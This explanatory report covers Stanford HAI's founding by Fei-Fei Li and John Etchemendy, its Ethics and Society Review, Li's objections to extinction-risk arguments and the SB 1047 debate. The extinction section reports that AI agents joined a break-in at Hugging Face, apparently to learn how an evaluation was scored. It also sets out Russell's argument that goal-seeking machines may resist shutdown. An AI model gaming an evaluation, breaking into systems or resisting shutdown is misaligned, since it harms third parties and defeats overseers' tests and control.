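# Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, founding co-directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI

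## The founding of the institute in 2019 and what it meant by human-centered AI

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician, launched the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) on 18 March 2019 and led it as co-directors. The institute funds AI research across Stanford University's seven schools, runs courses for outsiders such as executives and congressional aides, and advises governments on AI policy.

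Li moved from China to New Jersey at 15, helped run her parents' dry-cleaning shop and studied physics at Princeton. As a young professor she built ImageNet, a database of millions of labeled images that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition programs. ImageNet helped set off the 2012 boom in deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), as Gioino recounts in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (2026). Li has also directed the Stanford AI Lab and, during a sabbatical, was chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud. There, in 2018, she was drawn into the controversy over Project Maven, Google's work for the Pentagon on interpreting drone video.

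Etchemendy is a mathematical logician in Stanford's philosophy department. He was the university's provost, its chief academic officer, for a long time before he stepped down in 2017. He and Li both describe their careers as attempts to find out how the mind works, hers through cognitive science and AI and his through philosophy.

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time and is usually very expensive to train. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run AI models.

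### From a driveway to a launch

Li and Etchemendy described the founding in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019). In the summer of 2016, Etchemendy was buying the house behind Li's, and they talked in her driveway. As provost, he had pushed to bring technology into the humanities. Li wanted the humanities to contribute to AI. She told him that nearly everyone building it came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that too few were philosophers, historians or behavioral scientists and very few were women.

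Then she left for Google, where she saw how much money the industry was putting into AI and became more convinced that a university should have an institute of this kind. In 2017 she took the idea to Stanford's new president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne. She brought in two computer science colleagues to help develop it, James Landay, who studies how people interact with computers, and Chris Manning, who works on machine learning and language. When Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, Li asked him to direct the institute with her. Stanford HAI (2024) counts all four as founders, but the directors credit the idea to Li.

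In March 2018 Li published an article in the New York Times, "How to Make A.I. That's Good for People", arguing that human concerns should guide the technology. Synced's *Stanford University Launches ‘Human-Centered’ AI Institute* credits her with coining "human-centered AI" in that article. Stanford announced its plans for the institute in October 2018 and opened it in March 2019 before an audience of more than 900, with Bill Gates and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among the speakers. About 200 professors had committed at least part of their time to it. According to Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Etchemendy said that the founders did not believe they had the answers to AI's hard questions, and that the institute's biggest role would be to bring companies, governments and universities together to look for them.

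### The money and the faculty page

Stanford hoped to raise more than $1 billion for research, events, processing power and hiring, Higher Ed Dive reported, citing the Washington Post. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford launches ambitious new AI institute co-led by former Google exec* (2019) noted that MIT had set the same target for its new college of computing. The first donors are harder to identify, because Tessier-Lavigne thanked the supporters behind the "foundational funding" without naming them. Stanford University's *Stanford Institute For Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a list of donor-endowed posts, includes the directors' own post, the "Denning Co-Directorship", and Steve Denning of the investment firm General Atlantic sat on HAI's first advisory council. It is therefore reasonable to guess, but not to conclude, that the Denning family was an early donor.

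The council leaned heavily toward business. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, chaired it. Of the 17 members Adams lists, eight worked at investment firms and four at Microsoft, Google or Google's parent company. Only one, the former Stanford president John Hennessy, is listed with a university affiliation. Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, relayed questions about what the institute offered such a powerful group. In a talk on launch day, Kate Crawford, a researcher at New York University and Microsoft, treated oversight of AI as a question of power and doubted that the private sector could regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's report *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019).

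Etchemendy replied in Times Higher Education's *Stanford aims to keep its brainchild AI on straight and narrow* (2019) that he had dealt with Microsoft a fair amount and was impressed by its people's sincerity, including about when to turn a project down. He was vouching for their character, which would not reassure anyone worried about incentives. The ties have since grown into a formal program for companies. By March 2024 it had brought Stanford scholars $10 million in research grants and $9 million in cloud-computing credits. HAI put its total research funding at more than $40 million at the time. Landay defends the program by saying that influence runs both ways, since researchers learn what problems companies have and companies may pick up some human-centered practice.

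A louder complaint came within days of the launch. HAI had announced that the creators of AI must represent humanity, and on 21 March 2019 Chad Loder, a cybersecurity executive, noticed that none of the 121 professors on its website was Black. More than 100 of them appeared to be white and most were men, according to Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems*. A separate tally in Gizmodo's *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’* found 72 white men out of 114. Both outlets judged by appearance, so the exact numbers may be off, but no plausible correction would change the overall picture. After Gizmodo asked Stanford for comment, the institute added the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure to the page, apparently while the reporter was still writing.

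HAI conceded the point. It told Gizmodo that it was not where it should be and was recruiting 20 more professors with diversity as a priority, and it told Quartz that the problem would take years to fix. Two months later, Etchemendy acknowledged to Times Higher Education that computing lacks women and minorities, but he said a website glitch that mixed up photographs had made HAI look worse than it was. The criticism stung because it used the founders' own standard. Li had argued in the driveway that the wrong mix of people was building AI.

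### Three principles

The founding letter sets out three principles whose initials form the institute's acronym, HAI: human impact, augmentation and intelligence. HAI's grant calls best show what these principles mean for a working researcher.

Human impact means studying and forecasting what AI does to people, and steering its development accordingly. This is mostly work for social scientists, lawyers and humanists. One of the first projects HAI funded studied how self-driving cars would affect society. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* invites proposals on AI's effects on the economy, government and law, and on its history and cultural influence.

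Augmentation means using AI to extend what a person can do, while automation means having the machine do the task without the person. According to the founding letter, applications should augment human capabilities, "not replace humans". A researcher who follows this principle has to design for someone who stays in the job, such as a doctor or teacher.

Under the intelligence principle, Li and Etchemendy wanted AI "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence", so researchers would look to neuroscience and psychology for ideas. At the 2019 launch, Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, said that children generalize well from a few examples, while AI systems at the time needed vast amounts of data. Etchemendy called the principle a bet on where the field's progress would come from.

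The principles of intelligence and augmentation are in tension, because the closer a machine comes to the subtlety of a human mind, the easier it is to use it in place of a person. The principles are also not very binding. In the 2026 call, for grants of up to $75,000, HAI promises "preference" to projects that fit them. Seven years after the launch, Landay is still working out what human-centered AI means in practice, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). He wants researchers to consider the effects on users, communities and society from a project's first design through to its maintenance.

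### Does an AI tutor help a teacher or replace one?

The same AI tool can assist teachers or stand in for them, so "augment, not replace" is not a property that a tool simply has or lacks. One of HAI's larger early grants went to six professors who wanted to build a new generation of AI tutors and test them online and in schools. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR* how a faculty panel reviewed the plan for possible harm to society. The researchers had written that their tools would multiply what teachers could do, and would teach on their own only where no human was available. The panel asked what specifically made the system more useful as a multiplier than as a replacement.

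The researchers answered by citing research that ranked teaching among the jobs least likely to be replaced by AI, and by promising to design the system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room with the student. The panel accepted their answer.

The promise constrains the software but not the school that uses it. Suppose a school has four teachers with 25 students each, and the software tutor works so well that one teacher can manage 50. The head can keep all four and give every child more attention, or keep two and save two salaries. The program is the same either way, and a teacher is always in the room. Whether it augments or replaces teachers depends on the school's budget, which the researchers never see.

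Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who runs the Digital Economy Lab at HAI, has made the fullest case for choosing augmentation anyway. In a New York Times piece of May 2026, which HAI summarizes alongside its *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), he argues that firms can gain more from AI by making employees more productive than by cutting labor costs. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, he argues that workers keep their bargaining power, and with it their share of what a machine produces, when the machine makes them more valuable, but lose both when it can replace them. Brynjolfsson thinks that engineers, managers and tax law all favor imitating humans too much, which puts him at odds with a simple reading of HAI's intelligence principle.

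The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply that this draws the line in the wrong place, because automating one worker's task can help another worker. Navigation apps are the standard example. London's taxi drivers spent years memorizing the streets, a task an app now does by itself. The same app lets people who can drive but never learned the streets work as drivers. The tutor could have a similar effect. If it teaches algebra by itself, it takes work from specialist mathematics teachers, but it also lets a generalist run an algebra class in a school with no specialist.

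The reply shows that "augment, not replace" is incomplete as a design rule until someone specifies who gets augmented. Automation still harms some workers, such as the taxi driver with years of training. Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power still holds, but as a claim about how gains and losses are distributed across all workers, which nobody can determine from a research proposal.

### The Ethics and Society Review

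On launch day Crawford had complained that AI had no review process like the one in the social sciences. American universities do have institutional review boards, which check research for harm to the people who take part in it. Under federal rules, those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, and many decline to review AI projects without human subjects. In 2020 a group of Stanford professors set up the Ethics and Society Review to cover what those boards leave out, and HAI made grant money depend on it. The panel that questioned the AI tutor belonged to this review.

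1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then name principles for reducing those risks and explain how the research design applies them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit as usual and sends the ones it wants to fund to the panel.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a nearby field and one from a different one. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see only the comments.
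4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases, and decides which proposals pass and which need an answer from the researchers.
5. Those researchers respond, sometimes over several rounds. The panel then makes its recommendation to HAI, which keeps the final decision and releases the money.

The organizers added the requirement for principles and design choices after seeing early statements, in which researchers named a risk and then argued it was unlikely.

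In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 grant proposals. It sent back all six proposals for large grants and ten of the 35 for seed grants, but eventually supported every proposal. On 26 of the 35 seed grant proposals, panelists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and 23 of the 35 replied. All of them were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those who had passed at the first attempt would do so only if they had to. About 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, but in interviews only four of 16 researchers could point to a specific change. One of the four had made a big change, turning a project on buildings and well-being into one led by questions of privacy. Another interviewee said the last round of replies felt like busy work. Several wanted more help,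 and four asked for more specific instructions on what the statement should cover.

The researchers who ran the study, including the people who designed the review, give most of the reasons to read its results cautiously. They had no measure of what participants thought beforehand, and a few participants had applied to HAI because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The survey also left out the large grants, all of which had drawn objections from the panel. So there is decent evidence that the review makes researchers stop and think, some evidence that it changes projects, and none yet on whether it prevents harm. The promises researchers make can also offer little protection. One team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The panel let it through after the team agreed, among other things, to explain its privacy protections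 in every paper it published.

The panel has at least learned to question the institute's own slogan. In a submission to the National Science Foundation that Stanford HAI (2024) published, the scholars behind the review describe a hypothetical team building a tool to help doctors make decisions. The team worries that doctors will rely on it too much and offers "augmenting, not replacing" as its safeguard. The scholars write that panelists might well find this insufficient on its own and ask how the design reflects the principle. The review had handled more than 160 proposals by then, and HAI still required the statement in its 2026 call.

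### Who leads the institute now

Landay joined Li and Etchemendy as a co-director before the shared directorship ended. An earlier version of Stanford HAI's *Leadership* page lists Li as on leave and Landay as acting co-director alongside Etchemendy, and all three signed the institute's 2025 annual report as co-directors. Stanford HAI's *About* page lists Landay as sole director from 2026, and a Stanford announcement of 4 May that year describes him as "continuing" in the post. The co-directorship therefore ended in 2026, no later than 4 May.

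The same announcement made public HAI's merger with Stanford Data Science, an initiative that ran a computing cluster called Marlowe and a fellowship program for young researchers. The combined institute keeps HAI's name, and Landay stayed on as its director. Li became special adviser on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, and co-chairs HAI's advisory council with Hennessy. She keeps the titles of founding director and senior fellow. Etchemendy remains a senior fellow and adviser.

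Li also co-founded World Labs in 2024, a startup that builds "world models", AI systems meant to let machines understand three-dimensional space and move through it. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD, a rival of Nvidia, agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion, Oreskovic reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026). AMD announced on 16 November that the purchase had closed, and Li is now its executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to the chief executive, Lisa Su. HAI still lists her Stanford posts. According to Hennessy, one task of the council that Li co-chairs is to help the institute find the resources it needs. For an AI institute, those include the kind of chips that AMD sells.

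## Li's objections to talk of human extinction, and the replies

Li has argued since 2023 that the harm AI does now deserves more attention than the possibility that it wipes out humanity. At first she treated extinction as a fair subject for discussion, but she has since grown more impatient with such talk.

### What Li said from 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known scientist who disagrees with Li about the risk of extinction. He and two students won the 2012 contest built on Li's ImageNet database. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about AI's threat to human survival, and that October he and Li discussed AI in public in Toronto.

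In November Li told the Guardian that she was more concerned about risks that are "here and now", and Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* says the interview explains why existential worries are not her priority. She answered Hinton more directly in MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, published the same month. She respected his concern and thought people should discuss it, but found other risks "more pressing and urgent". She gave misinformation, disruption to work, bias and loss of privacy as examples, and called them all catastrophic for society too.

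Li's tone hardened in May 2024, when she said at Bloomberg's technology summit that the risk of human extinction was overhyped and belonged to science fiction.

In February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris, Li used the phrase "science, not science fiction" in her advice to governments. Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’* reports three principles she proposed. Policy should be based on what AI can do now, not on visions of utopia or apocalypse. It should be pragmatic, limiting unintended consequences while still rewarding innovation. And it should help everyone who works on AI, including universities and developers who share their models openly.

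In May 2025, Li told the interviewer Margaret Hoover in PBS's *Fei-Fei Li* that both "this technology would end humanity" and the belief that AI can do no wrong were hyperbole, and that neither was a good basis for policy. She preferred to regulate how AI is used. Early cars killed people, she said, and the country responded with seat belts and speed limits instead of shutting down Ford and General Motors.

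By June 2026 Li was complaining about the debate itself. CEOInterviews' *Fei-fei Li on AI public discourse* quotes her as saying at a Bloomberg event that doom and utopia had taken up all the attention, leaving a void "where real people live". She returned to the subject in August on Bloomberg's interview program The Circuit. *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that she criticized Silicon Valley's stories about human extinction and about machines ruling over people, without naming a company or an executive. She argued that such stories distract from real policy work, and said that anyone who claims to know better than everyone else what is best for humanity is dangerous.

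A month later, warnings from AI executives set off another public argument about extinction. Li does not appear to have commented on it or signed any statement on pacing AI development. Two long interviews with her came out in October, but she recorded both before 28 September. In her conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, released in December, she again refused to call AI either pure utopia or doomsday, according to the transcript in 钛媒体's *AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水*. That remark was about how to regulate technology in general, so it is not evidence of what she thought of the September dispute.

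### Are present harms more urgent?

Li argues for putting present harms first, and her examples are problems that already exist and that governments have some idea how to address. In an interview translated in 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she says that the technology that builds simulated worlds for training robots or testing medicines also makes deepfakes, and that what pains her most is that teachers are being left behind. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* (2024), from the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, she said that higher productivity does not automatically become shared prosperity.

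The usual reply is that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but smaller one. Some invented numbers help to show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose AI's present harms will cost a million lives over the coming decades, and a program of new rules would prevent a tenth of those deaths, saving 100,000 people. For the same money, a program of safety research would remove one hundredth of whatever risk of extinction there is. With 8 billion people alive, the research program does this well:

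| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 8 million |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800,000 |
| 1 in 800 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 |

The two programs come out even if the chance of extinction is 1 in 800. Li's order of priorities is right if the chance is lower than that, but the research should come first if it is higher. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%, far above that threshold. Li does not seem to have published an estimate.

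Li could put present harms first without assuming that the chance of extinction is tiny. If the research would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even point moves to 1 in 80, so she could accept a chance of nearly 1%. Her view therefore has to assume that extinction is very unlikely, that work done now would barely change the odds, or both. The second assumption is more plausible than it may sound, because research on today's systems may be wasted if the dangerous systems of the future work quite differently. But to rely on it, Li would have to argue that the work is premature, and calling the danger science fiction is not an argument for that.

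The arithmetic also has weaknesses. Nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety research removes, and anyone who makes up that number can put almost any imagined disaster at the top of the list. Deaths are also a poor measure of the harm from bias or lost work, which can ruin a life without ending it. The table can't show that Hinton is right, but it does show that "more urgent" is an incomplete argument, since a harm that comes sooner can still matter less.

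A more basic problem with her comparison to cars is that it depends on survivors learning from accidents. Seat belts and speed limits came after many fatal ones. This approach works well for deepfakes, biased hiring software and most of the other harms on her list, but it cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pass laws afterwards. People who think the risk is real therefore want safeguards in place beforehand, even though these are much harder to design.

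### Pattern predictors without intentions

Li's second argument is that chatbots "are not forms of intelligence with intentions, free will or consciousness", as she wrote in 2025, and that policymakers who understand this will avoid being distracted by far-fetched scenarios. She explained her reasoning at more length in a podcast for the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) transcribes the podcast in Chinese. In her account, a model learns from its training data which patterns are likely and then predicts new ones. She thinks this mathematical process explains what the model does, whether it is choosing the next word or answering a question, and she sees no evidence of anything beyond it.

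Even if all of that is true, it doesn't follow that the system is safe. One of the best examples comes from an interview Li and Etchemendy gave to the Hoover Institution in 2024. They described the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program from Google, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo made a move so strange that expert players took it for a mistake, and then it won. Etchemendy said the program recognized patterns in the board that people don't see. It beat Lee even though it had no wish to win in the sense that he did.

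Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the general argument that a machine good at achieving a goal will tend to find useful steps along the way, some of which may be harmful. For example, it may resist being switched off, even without any fear of death, because it can't finish the job once it is off. The argument applies to systems that select actions that lead to a result, and a pattern predictor can do that if its developers train it on tasks and let it act on a computer.

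In August 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scored. The agents did serious, coordinated harm whether or not they were conscious of anything, which counts against inferring that AI is not dangerous because it has no intentions. The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction, because breaking into a company's computers to learn about a test is far from being able to kill everyone, or having any reason to.

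Li's argument works against the fear that a machine will become conscious, come to hate people and turn on them. A machine would need feelings to hate people, and she is right that nobody has shown that today's models have them. Hinton's and Russell's arguments don't depend on this scenario.

### Etchemendy on biology and the singularity

Etchemendy goes further than Li in doubting what machines can become. When the Hoover interviewer Peter Robinson asked him whether an artificial system could have real intelligence, consciousness or emotions, he said he thought not. He argued that human desires and goals come from biology, and that AI has captured only the information-processing part of human life.

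They were discussing Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts a "singularity", a profound transformation of human abilities by technology, in 2045. Etchemendy called the date "insane". Li, to her own surprise, defended Kurzweil. She took him to mean a point at which technology's power disrupts society, and agreed with Robinson that this point had already arrived. Etchemendy thought she was being too generous. He took Kurzweil to mean that an AI system will become able to improve itself, and then improve the improved version, until it becomes a superintelligence, and he rejected that idea.

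He didn't explain in the interview why biology would prevent that cycle. Biology may well explain why people want things, but designing a better AI requires skill in mathematics, programming and running experiments. These are information processing, the part he says AI has captured. His argument therefore bears much more on whether a machine could be a person than on whether it could build a more capable machine.

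In a May 2024 essay for TIME, Li and Etchemendy had used the body for a different purpose, to argue against the claim that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are sentient, meaning that they have experiences of their own. Supporters of the claim point out that we usually believe people who report their feelings, so perhaps we should believe a chatbot that does the same. Li and Etchemendy replied with the example of hunger. A person who says "I'm hungry" is reporting on a body, with an empty stomach and low blood sugar. A model has no stomach, and produces the same sentence because those words are a likely continuation of the text it was given. They argued that pain, seeing red and falling in love also depend on a body, so a language model can't have those experiences either.

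The part about testimony is convincing. A model trained on millions of human reports of hunger would write "I'm hungry" whether or not it felt anything, so the sentence is no evidence either way.

The problem is their conclusion that there is nothing for the model to feel. Many philosophers are functionalists, who hold that a mental state depends on its role in a system, not on what the system is made of. On that view, a machine without a stomach might lack hunger and still have some other experience. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 that a thinker with no body or senses could still have conscious thoughts, although he thought the language models of the time were probably not conscious. People who have lost an arm sometimes feel pain in the missing hand, which suggests that brain activity can produce the feeling without the body part. Li and Etchemendy could fairly answer that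 such a brain has spent years attached to an arm. But that gives the body a role in how experience developed, which is a weaker claim than saying that no experience can exist without a body.

Li sounded more cautious in the Berggruen podcast. She described consciousness as a continuum, running from awareness through free will to agency, and said she had not seen clear evidence of human-like awareness in a machine-learning model. She still connected awareness with having a body. Saying that she has not seen clear evidence is easier to defend than saying "we know", and it is enough to support keeping consciousness out of AI policy for now.

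### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Li's complaint that talk of extinction crowds out real policy work would hold even if the risk were real, because it is about how the talk affects everyone else. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a sharper version of this complaint in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to win heavy regulation that would hurt competitors who share their models openly.

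Critics who like the industry much less than Li or Ng do have made similar charges. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centers and AI weapons while executives get very rich. AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favor. She wants them held liable under existing laws, as Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

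In August 2026 Li warned that if America doesn't show "a positive attitude and positive path toward AI, everybody loses", according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI*. She was worried about a public backlash, and half of Americans were then more worried than excited about AI in daily life. She partly blamed scientists, herself included, for communicating badly. A few days earlier, 小小 reports, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of the public's fear and said the industry deserved more criticism for failing to deliver the benefits it had promised.

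Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google in order to talk about the threat, which would be an odd thing to do if the threat were a scheme to help Google. His example doesn't clear executives of suspicion when they issue warnings while building more powerful models. But a suspicious motive can't settle whether a warning is true, and people who dismiss the warnings may have motives too. Li was running an AI startup when she made most of these remarks, and firms that build or supply AI have something to lose if the public takes the risk of extinction seriously.

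Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read news about catastrophic AI risks and others read about immediate harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms throughout.

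That is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only so much at once. It doesn't fully answer Li, whose complaint is about policymakers. Legislative time and front-page space are limited, and a survey can't measure either.

Some researchers worry about both kinds of harm and don't think people have to choose between them. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote in Science in 2024 that AI could worsen social injustice and enable mass surveillance, and that people could also lose control of it altogether. Several measures they proposed, such as protecting whistleblowers and letting regulators inspect companies, would help with both problems. For example, a rule requiring companies to report when their systems misbehave would apply equally to a biased loan decision and an escaped AI agent. Li's objection has little force against rules like these, though it has more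 against measures that address only extreme risks and burden small developers or universities, which was part of her complaint about SB 1047.

### Weapons

Weapons are hard to place in this argument because they are a present harm that could also grow into a catastrophe. In her memoir, Li listed killer robots among AI's "boogeymen" and compared AI with nuclear science. Robinson raised with her a warning from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, that nobody can tell what will happen when Chinese and American AI fighter planes meet in battle. She replied that a tool's destructive power doesn't mean that "we should collectively decide" to use it destructively. But Kissinger was describing two rival powers, and each might send up such planes without any collective decision, because it expects the other to.

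Etchemendy answered with a disaster from before modern AI. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. He blamed the ship's Aegis combat system, which he said had to be automated because people can't react fast enough. He said the disaster was no different in kind from what AI can do. He accepted that the military has many good uses for AI, but thought users must make sure the systems do what they intend.

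The example fits his point less well than he suggested. The American military's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was diving toward the ship. The captain then gave the order to fire. The passengers died even though a person was in charge throughout and had accurate information on the screens, which counts against the view that human control is enough to make a weapon safe.

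Li had to decide what to do about military AI herself in 2018, when Google staff were protesting against Project Maven. In internal emails that the New York Times obtained, she supported the contract but insisted that colleagues avoid "any mention or implication of AI" when announcing it, because weaponized AI was perhaps the field's most sensitive topic. She told the newspaper that it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project she thought would weaponize AI. Google chose not to renew the contract. In 2025 it dropped its pledge to avoid weapons, Gioino reports, and in spring 2026 some employees urged its chief executive to refuse classified military work.

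Isaacson raised the subject with Li in late 2026, when she was AMD's chief scientist. He asked which was more dangerous, the military use of AI or technology workers refusing to serve national security. She declined to choose. She said it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that any tool would stay out of war, which had used everything from stones to airplanes. She added that people sometimes need AI to defend peace, and sometimes need to control it so that it doesn't hurt anyone unnecessarily.

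Gioino calls this a shift, and Li's emphasis did change. In May 2025 she had told PBS simply that she didn't want to see technology harm people in war. But she could consistently hold both views, because in 2018 she was describing what she would refuse to work on and in 2026 she was predicting what armies would do. It is harder to tell what her refusal covers, because she supported Project Maven, which used AI to interpret pictures from military drones.

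## The California AI bills: Li's opposition in 2024 and her report in 2025

In 2024 Li's disagreement with people who fear extreme risks from AI extended to a California bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it to make developers of the largest models guard against disasters such as a biological attack. Li opposed the bill in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. Newsom then asked her to help lead a study of what the state should do instead, and a milder law, SB 53, followed in 2025.

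### What SB 1047 would have required

Legislators kept changing the bill, so it matters which version Li was criticizing. Her article came out on 6 August 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists one version dated 3 July and the next dated 19 August, so her criticisms are best checked against the July text.

That text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that level, the altered version counted as a "derivative" of the original.

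The bill dealt only with "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also protected whistleblowers, gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state, and required a yearly outside audit from 2028. The attorney general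 could sue a developer that broke these rules. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the fine could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Wiener had already narrowed the bill by then. The first draft had no cost condition, and at a town hall that Transformer's *Wiener* covers, he promised a change to stress that he was after only the "absolute largest models". A larger set of amendments came on 15 August, nine days after Li's article. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), differed from the July text in these ways:

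| | Text when Li wrote | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Yearly compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Main fines on developers | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
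| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a new board |

### Li's four objections

Fortune published Li's article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024). She first argued that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable as well as the culprit. She wrote that no developer, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", can predict every use of a model.

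The bill's $100 million threshold for training costs excluded budding coders. A developer would have been liable for misuse of its model only if the state showed that the developer had broken one of its own duties, and the bill defined "reasonable assurance" as less than practical certainty. Li had a point about other people's conduct, because a developer's safeguards also had to cover derivatives of its model. Suppose a company publishes a covered model, and a criminal group strips out its protections and uses it to plan an attack on the power grid. The company would have had to show that it had tested for such tampering and taken reasonable steps against it. The August amendments made clear that the company would not be liable for the attack if its model had given the group no material help.

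Li's second objection was that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model over the threshold. She wrote that people would stop building on open models, which anyone can download and alter, if someone could later delete them. The July text did require a developer to be able to shut down "a covered model", with no exception for one it had given away. But even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, and the shutdown requirement covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. It therefore didn't apply to a downloaded copy that a student was running in a lab. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had made the same point in June. Li was probably wrong about the law, though the drafting was loose enough that legislators tightened it in August.

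Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made a better version of this objection in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. He said a company that publishes a model can't track what strangers do to it, and that complying would remain a significant burden even after the amendments. The duties to safeguard derivatives and make their actions traceable did apply to open models. A cautious company might have decided not to publish its best model.

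Li's third objection, about universities, is strongest if companies would have reacted that way, because students and professors would then have lost models they study. She also argued that the bill might come to cover universities themselves. She conceded that their models fell below the threshold, but thought more public investment could push them over it. That would take a single training run costing as much as 1,300 of HAI's largest seed grants. She was asking for public investment in academic AI, but didn't mention that the bill proposed a public computing cluster for researchers.

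Finally, Li complained that the bill did not cover bias and deepfakes and that its threshold was arbitrary. She described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power or $100 million, but the bill required both. She was right that the bill left out those harms, but that is a weak reason to reject a law about weapons and cyberattacks. California could deal with deepfakes separately, and Newsom signed several bills on them that September.

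### A university team with $1 million

Take a university team that spends $1 million on computing to fine-tune an open model for medical research. Would SB 1047 have covered it?

In August 2024, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model of that summer, would not have been a covered model under the bill, however much the developer spent on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning counted only if the original model was itself covered, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well short of the 10^26 threshold.

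Suppose Meta later publishes a model above the line and the team spends $1 million on compute to fine-tune it. The bill's figures imply a rough price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, so $1 million buys about 10^24. The fine-tuning threshold was 30 times higher, so the team would have needed about $30 million to reach it. With $1 million, it would have made a derivative and had no developer's duties.

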